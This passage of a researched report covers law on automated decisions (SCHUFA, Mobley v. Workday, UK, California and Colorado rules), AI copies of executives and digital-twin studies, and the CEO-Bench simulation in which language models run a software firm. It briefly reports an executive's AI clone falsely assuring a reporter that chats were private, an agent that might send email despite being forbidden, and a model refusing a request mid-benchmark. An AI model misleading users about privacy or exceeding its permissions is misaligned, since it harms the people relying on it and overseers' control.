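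In November 2025, seven years after OQ complained, the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA's general description was not enough. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, the court required an individual account of the procedures and principles SCHUFA had actually applied to her, and ordered the commissioner to take action against the company.

### What the explanation must contain

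That standard came from a second CJEU ruling, in case C-203/22, over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had turned a customer away because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, rated the customer's credit standing as too low. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a customer can require the agency to describe what it actually did in a way that lets them understand which personal data it used and how.

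The court suggested that an agency could meet the duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. It might explain, for example, that an applicant with three unpaid bills would have passed with only one. Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy the duty, because most people could not use it to challenge the result. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest against the applicant's. National law cannot give trade secrets a blanket exemption.

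These requirements suit an ordinary scoring formula, because the agency can change one input and run the formula again. They may be harder to meet with a language model, which can write a fluent justification that has little to do with what produced its recommendation. Such a justification may not describe the procedure "actually applied".

### Proving that the bank relied on the score

A rejected borrower also has difficulty proving that the bank "draws strongly" on a score, because the evidence is in the bank's files. German courts at first disagreed about what she must prove. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a regional court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's scores were decisive and awarded one claimant €3,000, but higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg demanded specific evidence about the individual refusal.

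Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave each side a partial win in four parallel cases on 21 October 2026, when it set aside parts of the judgments under appeal and sent the cases back. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs already had their scores and a list of the types of data used, but wanted to know how the method worked. According to the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), if a refusal follows promptly after SCHUFA has sent a score, courts will presume that the score caused it, so the borrower no longer needs the bank's internal memos to prove the link.

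But she has no right to the fuller explanation until a score has harmed her. Hubrig objects that people should be able to examine a scoring system before it excludes them. Austria's highest administrative court took a similarly narrow view of the right in June 2026, confirming that the mere possibility of harm from an automated decision does not trigger it (VwGH, 2026).

Scoring will continue in Germany. A new provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026, and PayTechLaw describes the draft as an attempt to use the exception for decisions that national law authorises. The CJEU has not yet ruled on whether the provision qualifies for that exception.

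### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, the best-known case concerns discrimination, and the defendant is again a company that supplied scores to others. Workday sells personnel software that many employers use to screen job applicants. Appalach AI's *Workday AI Hiring Class Action* recounts that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after companies that used its screening tools rejected him more than 100 times. One of the main claims is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to.

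Workday replied that it was not the employer. But federal employment law also covers an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on that basis. In her view, a software vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She distinguished such delegation from the use of software that mechanically applies criteria the employer has set. One of Mobley's rejections had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no person had looked at his application.

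Under this theory, an employer that delegates its rejections stays liable for them, and the vendor may be liable too. If the theory holds up, it would weaken vendors' usual argument that their customers make the decisions. But the 2024 ruling did not find that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

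In May 2025, in *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a preliminary collective action, which let Mobley's lawyers invite other rejected applicants aged 40 or over to join. Workday argued that its tools worked differently for different employers, but the judge found that Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, 2025). Workday also denied that it rejected anyone. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, she answered that a low score might qualify as a recommendation. She did not regard the collective's possible size, which could reach hundreds of millions of people, as a reason to refuse.

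The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) cautions that the standard at this stage is low and that defendants usually ask the court to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence. Some of that evidence has to come from Workday's customers, because they know what happened to each applicant after the software scored them.

The case is still undecided. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join. Law360's case page *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists two further defeats for Workday. In June 2026 the company failed to remove claims under California law, and in July it failed to get an immediate appeal against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Federal appeals courts for two other regions have ruled that they cannot, so the age claim could still fail on appeal. Private suits like this one have become more important because the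 president ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the federal employment regulator had backed Mobley before that order.

### How much human involvement is enough

Newer laws try to say directly when a person's part in a decision is too small to count.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What brings a decision under the rule |
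|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 | The decision is solely automated; this includes a credit score on which the recipient "draws strongly" |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | These provisions in force since 5 February 2026 | There is no meaningful human involvement |
| California: privacy agency's regulations | In force since 1 January 2026; firms already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
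| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Signed 14 May 2026; due to take effect 1 January 2027 | The technology "materially influences" the decision |

The British act replaced the UK's version of Article 22, which barred firms from letting software make significant decisions about people, with some exceptions. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by Erskine-Fox, describes how the act now permits these decisions for most personal data, with safeguards. The firm must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to contest the result and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

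Parliament largely left "meaningful" undefined, though the act requires firms to consider how far a decision rests on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. According to a summary on the website of the legal directory Chambers, the guidance mainly requires that a person's involvement is active and genuine, and that the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

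California's regulations, which the state's privacy agency completed in September 2025, are the most specific about what a reviewer must do. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output and use it in the decision, must analyse that output together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these conditions is not met, the technology counts as having substantially replaced the reviewer. The firm must then give people notice and information about the decision and, in some cases, the chance to opt out.

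Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI, before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the replacement covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions. Firms must give notice and keep records, and people get certain rights, including human review. Particle's *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework* reports that the law covers scores and rankings that only guide a decision, and that the attorney general is to clarify key terms. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the start date.

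The EU may also change Article 22, though probably by less than the European Commission wanted. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the Commission proposed that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from the general ban. The proposal would have widened an exception without changing the meaning of "solely", so it would not have settled how much a human reviewer must do.

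A draft compromise among the member states has since dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, which gives the view of a network of digital-rights groups. The draft is not law, and the European Parliament also has a say. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI half of the package on 7 May 2026, but by June the two halves had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Until the EU adopts an amendment, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

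### A recruiter who confirms 200 rejections an hour

Suppose a vendor's software scores job applicants and marks the weakest for rejection. A recruiter must click "confirm" before each rejection goes out, and she confirms 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds. This is level 5 on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, so the software is formally only advising, but the recruiter might not count as the decision-maker in law.

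**European Union.** If the employer follows nearly every score, a court could well hold that the score is the decision, as in SCHUFA. That case was about credit, but the GDPR's preamble gives recruiting without human intervention as an example of automated decision-making, and Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* predicted that the reasoning would spread. The argument is weaker if the employer runs the scoring software itself, because there is no outside agency that could escape the duty to explain. The dispute would then be about whether 18 seconds of attention stops the employer's own decision from being "solely" automated.

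Under UK law, the recruiter is probably not making the decision. She acts before the rejection takes effect and may have the authority to change it, but it is hard to call her involvement active if she sees only a name and a score. The employer could keep the arrangement if it provided the safeguards.

Under California's regulations, the recruiter is not deciding if she looks only at the score, because she must also analyse other relevant information. Eighteen seconds is hardly enough time to analyse a CV.

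The employer's duties under Colorado law would very likely apply whether or not she is the one deciding, because a score that settles most rejections also materially influences them. For the same reason, her click would do little to protect the employer or the vendor in a discrimination suit like Mobley's, where the issue is what the software contributed and whom it disadvantaged.

Her speed alone doesn't determine whether she is making the decisions. Suppose 150 of the 200 applicants lack a licence the law requires for the job, and she can check this in six seconds each. That takes 15 minutes and leaves her 54 seconds for each of the other 50. She would then have a better claim to be deciding, at least about the licences. Her claim would also be stronger if she opened the applications, could reject the software's advice without asking a manager, and had no hourly target that made disagreement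 impractical. It would be much weaker under the ICO's draft guidance if the emails went out automatically and she could only reverse the decisions later.

Her rate of agreement is useful evidence but easy to misread. If she confirms 198 of 200 recommendations, she may be following the software blindly, or she may have judged each case herself and found the software nearly always right. The employer's records would look the same either way. The employer could check by giving her some applications without a recommendation, or with a deliberately wrong one, before any decision is final. If she confirms the wrong recommendations too, she isn't deciding. None of the four rules clearly requires such a test, but its results would be better evidence than a record of her confirmations.

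### The incentive to add a token reviewer

A law that applies only when no person is involved gives firms a reason to involve one as cheaply as possible. A bank could hire clerks to approve its software's refusals and then argue that Article 22 no longer applied. If the argument succeeded, applicants would lose their right to an explanation even though the clerks changed none of the decisions. The same incentive appears in respectable advice to lenders. PayTechLaw says that lenders wanting to avoid the strict rules must show that the score plays only a supporting role, and that documented human involvement may help them do so.

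Regulators look at the quality of the human involvement. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European privacy regulators warned that firms could not escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A routine approval that had no influence on the result did not count, and the reviewer needed both the authority and the competence to change the result. The ICO's draft and California's three conditions apply the same idea.

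This definition works, because the clerks in the example would fail every version of it, but enforcing it is harder. A regulator has to find out what a reviewer reads and how often she disagrees with the score, and the employer holds that information. The German presumption about prompt refusals helps an individual borrower, but it doesn't help a regulator choose which of thousands of firms to inspect. Firms also appear not to be meeting the standard. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. In a later document, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that firms apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

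A firm that follows the guidance in good faith may still not get better decisions, since the experiments on human review showed that conscientious reviewers can make a good system's results worse. The legal tests establish whether a person had a real opportunity to decide, but not whether she used it well.

Because duties under Colorado's approach depend on the software's influence, a firm has little to gain by paying someone just to click, and it can spend the money on a proper explanation or a useful appeal. The disadvantage is that the law will probably also cover employers whose recruiters read every application and treat the score as one factor among many. They would then have to provide the same notices and records as an employer whose recruiter has 18 seconds per application.

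## AI systems trained on a chief executive's messages

Some companies have given a language model an executive's old messages so that it answers questions as that executive would. Unlike a credit or hiring score, which comes from the same formula whoever receives it, such a model is meant to imitate one person's judgement. If the imitation were faithful, letting the model decide routine matters might seem a small step, because the judgement would in a sense still be the executive's.

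### The Wade Test

In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) tested whether employees of Zapier could tell their chief executive, Wade Foster, from an AI copy of him. Zapier is an all-remote company that sells automation software. Running Remote, a conference for such companies, calls the copy the "Wade Bot".

The blog post *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking To...* describes how researchers gave a language model Foster's internal and external messages, including emails and Slack chats. They had both Foster and the bot answer 10 real questions from a session in which new hires could ask him anything, then invited all 800 employees to identify who had written each answer. About 90% of the 105 who took part had been at the company for at least three years, which gave them plenty of time to learn how Foster writes.

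They correctly identified whether Foster or the bot had written an answer 59% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of Foster's answers but mistook 43% of the bot's for his.

Employees rated an answer as less helpful when they believed a machine had written it, whoever the real author was. Choudhury and colleagues ran a second study with a general audience, using public statements by chief executives and AI imitations of them, and an AI label lowered the ratings whether or not it was true. People blaming bad answers on machines could explain the first result but not the second. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports a similar drop in ratings for supervisors. When supervisors used little AI, 95% of people found their messages professional, but only 69% to 73% did when supervisors relied on it heavily.

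The experiment measured whether the bot sounded like Foster. The bot didn't have to choose between options, and nobody checked whether its answers would have led to good decisions. Choudhury and colleagues describe the AI as "trained on the CEO's prior communications", but people use that phrase both for fine-tuning a model and for pasting messages into its instructions, so the description doesn't show which technique produced the 59%.

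### Fine-tuning, retrieval and written principles

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing director wants a copy of herself. Training software runs through her messages and adjusts the model's internal settings so that the words she actually wrote become more probable. In the standard method, it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(next word, given the words before it)

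Here p is the probability the model gave to the word she used. The sum has no term for whether her decision worked, so an email awarding a disastrous contract counts as much as an email awarding a good one.

Retrieval gives a model passages from the company's documents without changing the model itself. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's instructions.

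The cheapest method is to write down how the director decides, in a page or two, and include that every time.

| Method | What it captures well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Her tone, habits and recurring positions | It blends old views with new ones, can invent facts in her voice, and needs repeating when policy changes |
| Retrieval | Particular facts and past decisions, with a document that staff can open and check | It can miss a passage with unusual wording or return one that a later policy replaced |
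| Written principles | Her stated priorities, which she can read and correct | They describe how she thinks she decides, and seldom say which principle wins when two conflict |

Zapier now appears to use the last two. According to Running Remote's *Your Next Coworker Is a Twin*, the company has built a "company brain" that holds its strategy, values and team charters and connects to tools such as Slack. Foster has also written a "how to work with me" document, in which he instructs his AI agent to be direct and to challenge his assumptions. As a test, he asked the agent to help rebuild Zapier's pricing because of one customer complaint. It refused, on the grounds that one complaint was too little evidence. Such disagreement is useful in an adviser, but there is no particular reason to expect it from a model that merely imitated Foster.

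### What an archive of messages leaves out

Suppose a purchasing director has turned down the cheapest packaging bid four times in five years, each time emailing her team something like "Let's go with the second one." In two cases the finance chief had told her by phone that the cheapest bidder was nearly insolvent. In the third, the samples leaked. The fourth rejection was a mistake, because the bidder has since served a competitor well. A model trained only on the emails might learn to treat a low price as a reason to reject a bid. It would then turn down a cheap, solvent bidder with good samples, in a message that read like one of hers.

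An archive of a chief executive's messages leaves out her reasons when her colleagues already knew them or heard them aloud. It includes her mistakes, but nothing marks them as mistakes. The archive also goes out of date. If the firm runs short of cash next year, she may start to favour low bids, while five years of emails still show her preferring higher ones.

A model trained on a director's messages could conceivably decide better than she does, by being more consistent. If she is harsher on bids that arrive on Friday afternoons, a model that has learned her usual policy may judge those bids like any others. Jabarian and Henkel also credited consistency for the AI interviewer's better hires. But consistency removes only her erratic mistakes, so if she always underrates new suppliers, the model will too.

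Collecting more messages may not help much. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven language models a company's Slack archive of 27,188 messages, without fine-tuning them, and asked how much each employee knew about various subjects. The best model's estimates differed by 21% on average from the employees' own ratings, which may have been inaccurate themselves. Accuracy depended little on how many messages an employee had written, though the number ranged from a handful to more than 10,000. Predicting what someone will decide seems harder than estimating what she knows.

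### How well copies predict their originals

Research on "digital twins", which are AI models of particular people, tests prediction more directly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics. They made each twin by putting all of a person's answers into the instructions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would apply for a certain job or share a certain article.

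They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap expressed as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also calculated a correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers too.

| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
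|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model, knowing nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The model with the person's full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins were 75% accurate, but the model reached 73% without any information about the person. The generic model therefore accounted for about 88% of the twins' advantage over random answers. The full record helped the twins tell people apart, but the correlation of 0.20 is weak, about the same as between height and intelligence.

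Earlier studies reported higher accuracy. Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built the dataset that the 2025 mega-study used. Their twins matched people's answers about 88% as accurately as those people matched their own answers when asked again. They also cite a study with twins based on interviews, which scored 85% on the same kind of measure. Peng and colleagues point out that both tests used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data, and that the *Twin-2K-500* test did not compare the twins with a generic model. That omission is understandable in a first test of a new dataset, but a company quoted "88%" by a vendor should ask what the model scores with no personal data.

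The twins' answers were also closer, on average, to the generic model's than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. They showed knowledge that those people lacked and more acceptance of algorithmic hiring. When an executive's messages give little guidance, her copy is likely to recommend what the vendor's model would have recommended to anybody. Because the recommendation arrives under her name, her staff will read it as her opinion. Park's worry that vendors hold some of the real authority over a firm's decisions would then apply with extra force.

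No method of building the twins did much better. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record performed almost as well. Peng and colleagues also tried a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, and newer models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation they got was 0.23, from ordinary GPT-4.1 at its least random setting. Fine-tuning seems to work better for predicting groups. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned on 2.9 million survey responses and beat GPT-4o by 12% to 13% at matching the spread of answers in new studies. An executive's copy has to predict one person's answers, though, and a model can match the spread without doing that.

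These studies tested members of the public answering questionnaires. An executive may be easier to predict because she decides similar cases repeatedly and leaves a record of her actions as well as her stated views. The strongest models of late 2026 might also use such a record better than the models tested. Still, the results suggest that a company should start by assuming that its copy is mostly a generic model imitating the executive's style, and look for evidence that it is more than that.

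### What companies let the copies do

The best-known copies mostly give presentations. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, had an avatar deliver highlights of an earnings report in 2025, as Eadicicco reports in *Want to get ahead?* Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, used one for his opening comments on an earnings webinar, according to *why ai boss clones might never catch on at work* (2026). Customers Bank's Sam Sidhu used a digital twin for part of the bank's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, according to IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*. The same article mentions a rumour that Meta was building a copy of Mark Zuckerberg.

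Other systems answer questions. Klarna opened a telephone hotline to an AI version of Siemiatkowski, which took more than 3,000 calls about topics such as refunds and payment options. In 2026 the company's marketing chief created a copy of himself that staff could complain to about budget cuts, according to *Boss Created An AI Version Of Himself* (Mattes, 2026). At the sports brand Salomon, about 40 people could consult a copy of the chief executive, and new hires used it most.

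AI copies of executives come closest to making decisions when they screen ideas before the executive hears them. Jeremy Allaire runs Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar. He gave Anthropic's Claude his interviews, public writing and internal communications, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). More than 1,000 employees can now talk to the resulting copy before they bring something to him. The copy only gives advice, but an employee who describes a new product to it and gets a discouraging answer might drop the idea before Allaire hears of it. The copy would then in effect have rejected a proposal, with no record that anyone had made a decision.

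None of these accounts describes a copy that may sign a contract or approve spending. The closest is the one that the consultant Mark Thomas built of himself. Thomas told IT Brew that it has "decision rights" up to a threshold and must pass anything above that to a person. He said these guardrails took five weeks to build, but he still thinks such twins aren't ready to deal directly with clients and employees. Foster's agent at Zapier is more limited. It can read his email and draft replies, but its permissions block it from sending them. Running Remote explains that an agent told never to send email might obey 999 times and send one on the thousandth.

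An AI copy of a chief executive might commit the company by accident, even without permission to do so. In many legal systems, a company has to honour promises made by someone it has allowed to appear authorised, and few people appear more authorised than the chief executive. It is less clear how far this rule applies to a chatbot that speaks in the chief executive's voice, but such copies do make mistakes. In Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025), a reporter asked a copy of Dara Ladjevardian, who runs the cloning company Delphi, whether Ladjevardian could see their chat. The copy replied that it was totally private. The real Ladjevardian said that he could read the chats, and that the answer was probably a "bug".

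### Other people's messages

An executive can consent to having a model trained on her messages, but her mailbox also contains messages from people who haven't consented. A purchasing director's emails might mention a buyer's illness, a pay dispute and a complaint about a colleague. If the company fine-tunes a model on them, the model could repeat any of this to anyone who asks the right question, and removing one person's messages afterwards may require retraining it. Retrieval is easier to control, because the software can check who is asking before it opens a document, and an administrator can delete the document. Zapier uses software to scan additions to its company brain for personal data about employees and customers. The software rejects additions that contain such data or alerts someone.

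Permission to send a message also doesn't cover training an AI system on it. Scott Likens of the accounting firm PwC told Eadicicco that companies should use only data already approved for the copy's purpose, such as sharing information with employees. Asking staff for consent is a weak safeguard on its own because they may find it hard to refuse their employer.

Employees may object even to a lawful use. In Discourse's *how i use ai as the co ceo of a remote company* (2026), the co-chief executive of the forum-software company describes proposing an AI analysis of the mood in staff discussions. Employees objected that it felt like surveillance, and the co-chief executive now thinks they were right. Companies may also make AI copies of ordinary employees, and those who have left can't correct what the copies get wrong. People's Daily's *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo*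 (2026) reports that a video-game media company in the Chinese province of Shandong had staff consult an AI avatar of a former colleague, which introduced itself as such and invited questions.

### Testing a copy on later decisions

A company that wanted to let an AI copy of its chief executive decide would need evidence about the copy's decisions. The obvious test is to give the model the executive's messages up to some date and ask it to make the decisions she faced afterwards.

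The company could choose 1 January 2025 as the cut-off and collect the 200 small contracts that the purchasing director awarded in the following year, each between two finalists. For every contract, someone who doesn't know how it turned out writes a brief from the documents that existed when she made the decision. The copy and the same model without any of her messages each pick a bidder. The second model is included because the mega-study showed how well a generic model can do alone.

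The model's general training data should also end before the cut-off. Otherwise it may include the news that one of the bidders went bankrupt. Peng and colleagues saw a similar problem when their twins showed a strong preference for default options in a famous experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the models' training data included the famous one.

Agreement with the director is easy to count but is weak evidence about whether to delegate. Suppose that she chose the better bidder in 140 of the 200 cases and the copy agreed with her in 160. With two bidders in each case, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If she was wrong in all 40 disagreements, the copy chose the better bidder in 180 cases. If she was right in all 40, it did so in only 100. A copy that agrees with her 80% of the time could therefore be much better than she is or no better than chance.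 A perfect copy would be right in 140 cases and repeat all 60 of her mistakes.

The company has to judge the copy's choices and the chief executive's by their outcomes, and only the 40 cases where they disagreed can show which chooses better. The copy would need to be right in at least 27 of them for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If judging an outcome is a matter of opinion, the judges shouldn't know whether the copy or the chief executive made the choice, since the Wade Test found that people mark down anything they think a machine wrote.

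Past tenders don't show how the rejected bidders would have performed. For contracts that are small and easy to cancel, the company could instead test the director and her AI copy on new tenders. Each chooses a supplier separately, and when they disagree, the company tosses a coin to decide whose choice to follow. After a year, it can compare late deliveries and costs between the disputed contracts where it followed the director and those where it followed the copy.

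*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes the related point that predicting held-out answers doesn't establish how many real people a study can do without. An archive of decisions may suit the test better than an archive of messages, and at least one board system draws on board decisions since 2008. But a chief executive may buy only three companies in a decade, which is too small a sample wherever the cut-off date falls. The test works best for frequent, modest choices with results that arrive within months, such as packaging orders under £10,000.

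## Testing AI systems as chief executives in simulated companies

A chief executive makes too few large decisions for anyone to judge an AI copy of her by its record. In a simulation, an AI system can run a company hundreds of times without ruining a real firm. It also has complete authority, setting prices and spending the budget without human approval. But simulations test only whether a system is good enough, because a simulated company usually has no board that could reverse a bad decision, and nobody has to answer for one.

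### A software company for 500 days

In *CEO-Bench*, the most detailed of these tests, Princeton researchers Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 language models each run NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. If its cash falls below zero, it is bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise the score is the cash on the last day.

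Each week, the model makes decisions by writing short programs that can call 34 tools. It can set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, fund product development, rent server capacity, negotiate with large customers, pay for market research and post on a simulated social network. It can also search 19 tables of company records.

The customers fall into 26 groups with different budgets and standards. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. A customer subscribes if a plan meets both limits and cancels once no plan does. The model has no access to these preferences, so it has to infer them from sign-ups, cancellations and complaints. Satisfied customers improve the company's reputation, which brings in more customers, and unhappy ones damage it.

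In words, the company's cash changes each day like this:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscription payments + revenue from adverts inside the product − server capacity − computing that customers use − support − product development − advertising and fees for new leads − research

Timing is the hard part because most costs leave the account every day, while each subscriber pays once every 30 days and a research project may take weeks to improve the product. In the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before the company began to grow. A manager who cut spending at that point would have missed the growth, although continuing to spend on a bad product would have bankrupted the company.

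Competitors occasionally raise the quality that customers expect, and they can match between 20% and 50% of the company's accumulated general improvements. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on these, while xAI's Grok 4.20 spent 11% and its company never survived beyond day 59. The task became much easier when Chen and colleagues removed the competitors.

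### Large profits and frequent bankruptcies

Each model ran the company three times. These are some of the results, with the score of a simple program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model:

| System | Cash after best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | None in its one reported run |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
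| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | No run finished | 3 of 3 |

Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only the top three models ever finished with more than their starting $1 million. The three models that never went bankrupt all lost more than 60% of their money, so no model in this test both avoided bankruptcy in every run and made a profit.

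The profitable runs followed different strategies. Fable 5 kept revising its plans and still had customers in the final week. Opus 4.8 attracted more customers early on, then became passive and had none left by the middle of the simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol grew fastest, then wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. The score measures only cash, so this run counts as a success, but a real owner would object to a chief executive who left a growing software firm with cash and no customers.

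The software around the model also made a large difference. A language model needs other software to run its commands, store its notes and determine how much of the history it receives. Chen and colleagues wrote a minimal version that clears the history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only the instructions and a notes file. They then tried Fable 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code and Sol with OpenAI's Codex, both popular tools for programmers. With these tools, the models acted less often per simulated day and performed worse. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was the tools' instructions, which were written for software engineering. Each score therefore applies to a model combined with particular software, and a company that changed either would need to repeat its tests.

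The results changed between versions of the study too. On their June 2026 project page, Chen and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 among the models whose best run ended above $1 million, but in the later paper its best completed run ended with $33,260. They also reported on the June page that one of Fable 5's runs stopped because the model refused a request, and that Opus 4.8 sometimes stood in for it during the other two for the same reason. If Opus 4.8 also stood in during the later paper's runs, it contributed to the $12.6 million.

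### Best of three, in one market

Reporting the best of three runs flatters an erratic model. If a model succeeds a third of the time, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Sol's average over its three runs was about $3.8 million, counting each bankruptcy as zero. Fable 5's must lie between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, because one of its companies failed and another can't have beaten its best. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of such companies might be happy with those averages. Someone who owns a single company gets one run. (Chen and colleagues do publish the bankruptcy counts and plot every run, so a careful reader can see all this.)

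All the runs used the same random seed, the number that determines a simulation's chance events. This makes the comparison between models fairer, since none of them gets a luckier market. But a model's three runs then show only how much its own behaviour varies, not how it would cope with a different market. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a similar test with a one-year start-up, used three seeds for each of 12 models, which is better than one but still few.

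The rule-based program had advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues chose this version after trying 24 on the same seed that the models later faced. They also had it advertise through the most effective channel for its customers, which the models had to discover. The program fixes its prices at the start, sells to one customer group, and spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and $750 a day on advertising to it. It adjusts server capacity to recent use and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. Its result shows that a steady plan could earn $15.8 million in this market and that the models missed it, but not that a manager without hindsight would have found it.

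A comparison with experienced managers would help more, but Chen and colleagues report no human players, so we don't know whether a good manager would earn $50 million or go bankrupt by day 100. Their estimate that a company could earn at most about $2.2 billion doesn't show how well a human would do. It assumes that the company wins and keeps nearly every possible customer, and then cuts the total by roughly half to allow for friction.

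The researchers also tried a 50-day version, in which no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with. They take this as evidence that models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. But 50 days may be too short to earn back the initial investment, given how much cash even the best run had lost by day 30.

### How many runs would be enough?

Three runs reveal very little about how often a system fails. Let p be the chance that a run ends in bankruptcy. If runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that n clean runs leave open, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

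p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

So Qwen could bankrupt most of the companies it runs and still complete three runs without a bankruptcy. Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. When one model survives all three runs and another fails all three, the difference could be due to chance. If two equally reliable models failed three of their six runs between them, all three failures would fall on the same model one time in ten.

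For large n the limit is close to 3/n, so a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%. If one run ends in bankruptcy, the tester needs 473 runs in total. This is affordable in a simulator. Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees, so 300 runs of that length would cost about $80,000. Each run should have a different seed, because 300 runs on seed 42 would mostly measure how the model does in one market.

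By the same arithmetic, a system that rarely makes serious mistakes can still fail often. The simulation lasts about 71 weeks. A system with a 99% chance of getting through each week without a fatal error has only a 49% chance (0.99⁷¹) of reaching the end. The survival rate in CEO-Bench was close to this, at 48% of all runs, though the models differed widely and the failures were not evenly spread. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 71 weeks, a system would have to limit fatal errors to about one week in 7,000.

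In a real company, unlike at NovaMind, someone can be in a position to notice a bad week and undo the decisions made in it. Fewer mistakes are then fatal, so the company can tolerate a higher rate of them. The power to reverse decisions is therefore very valuable when the system's reliability is uncertain, as it will be after any practical number of trials outside a simulator.

### Newer models in a shared market

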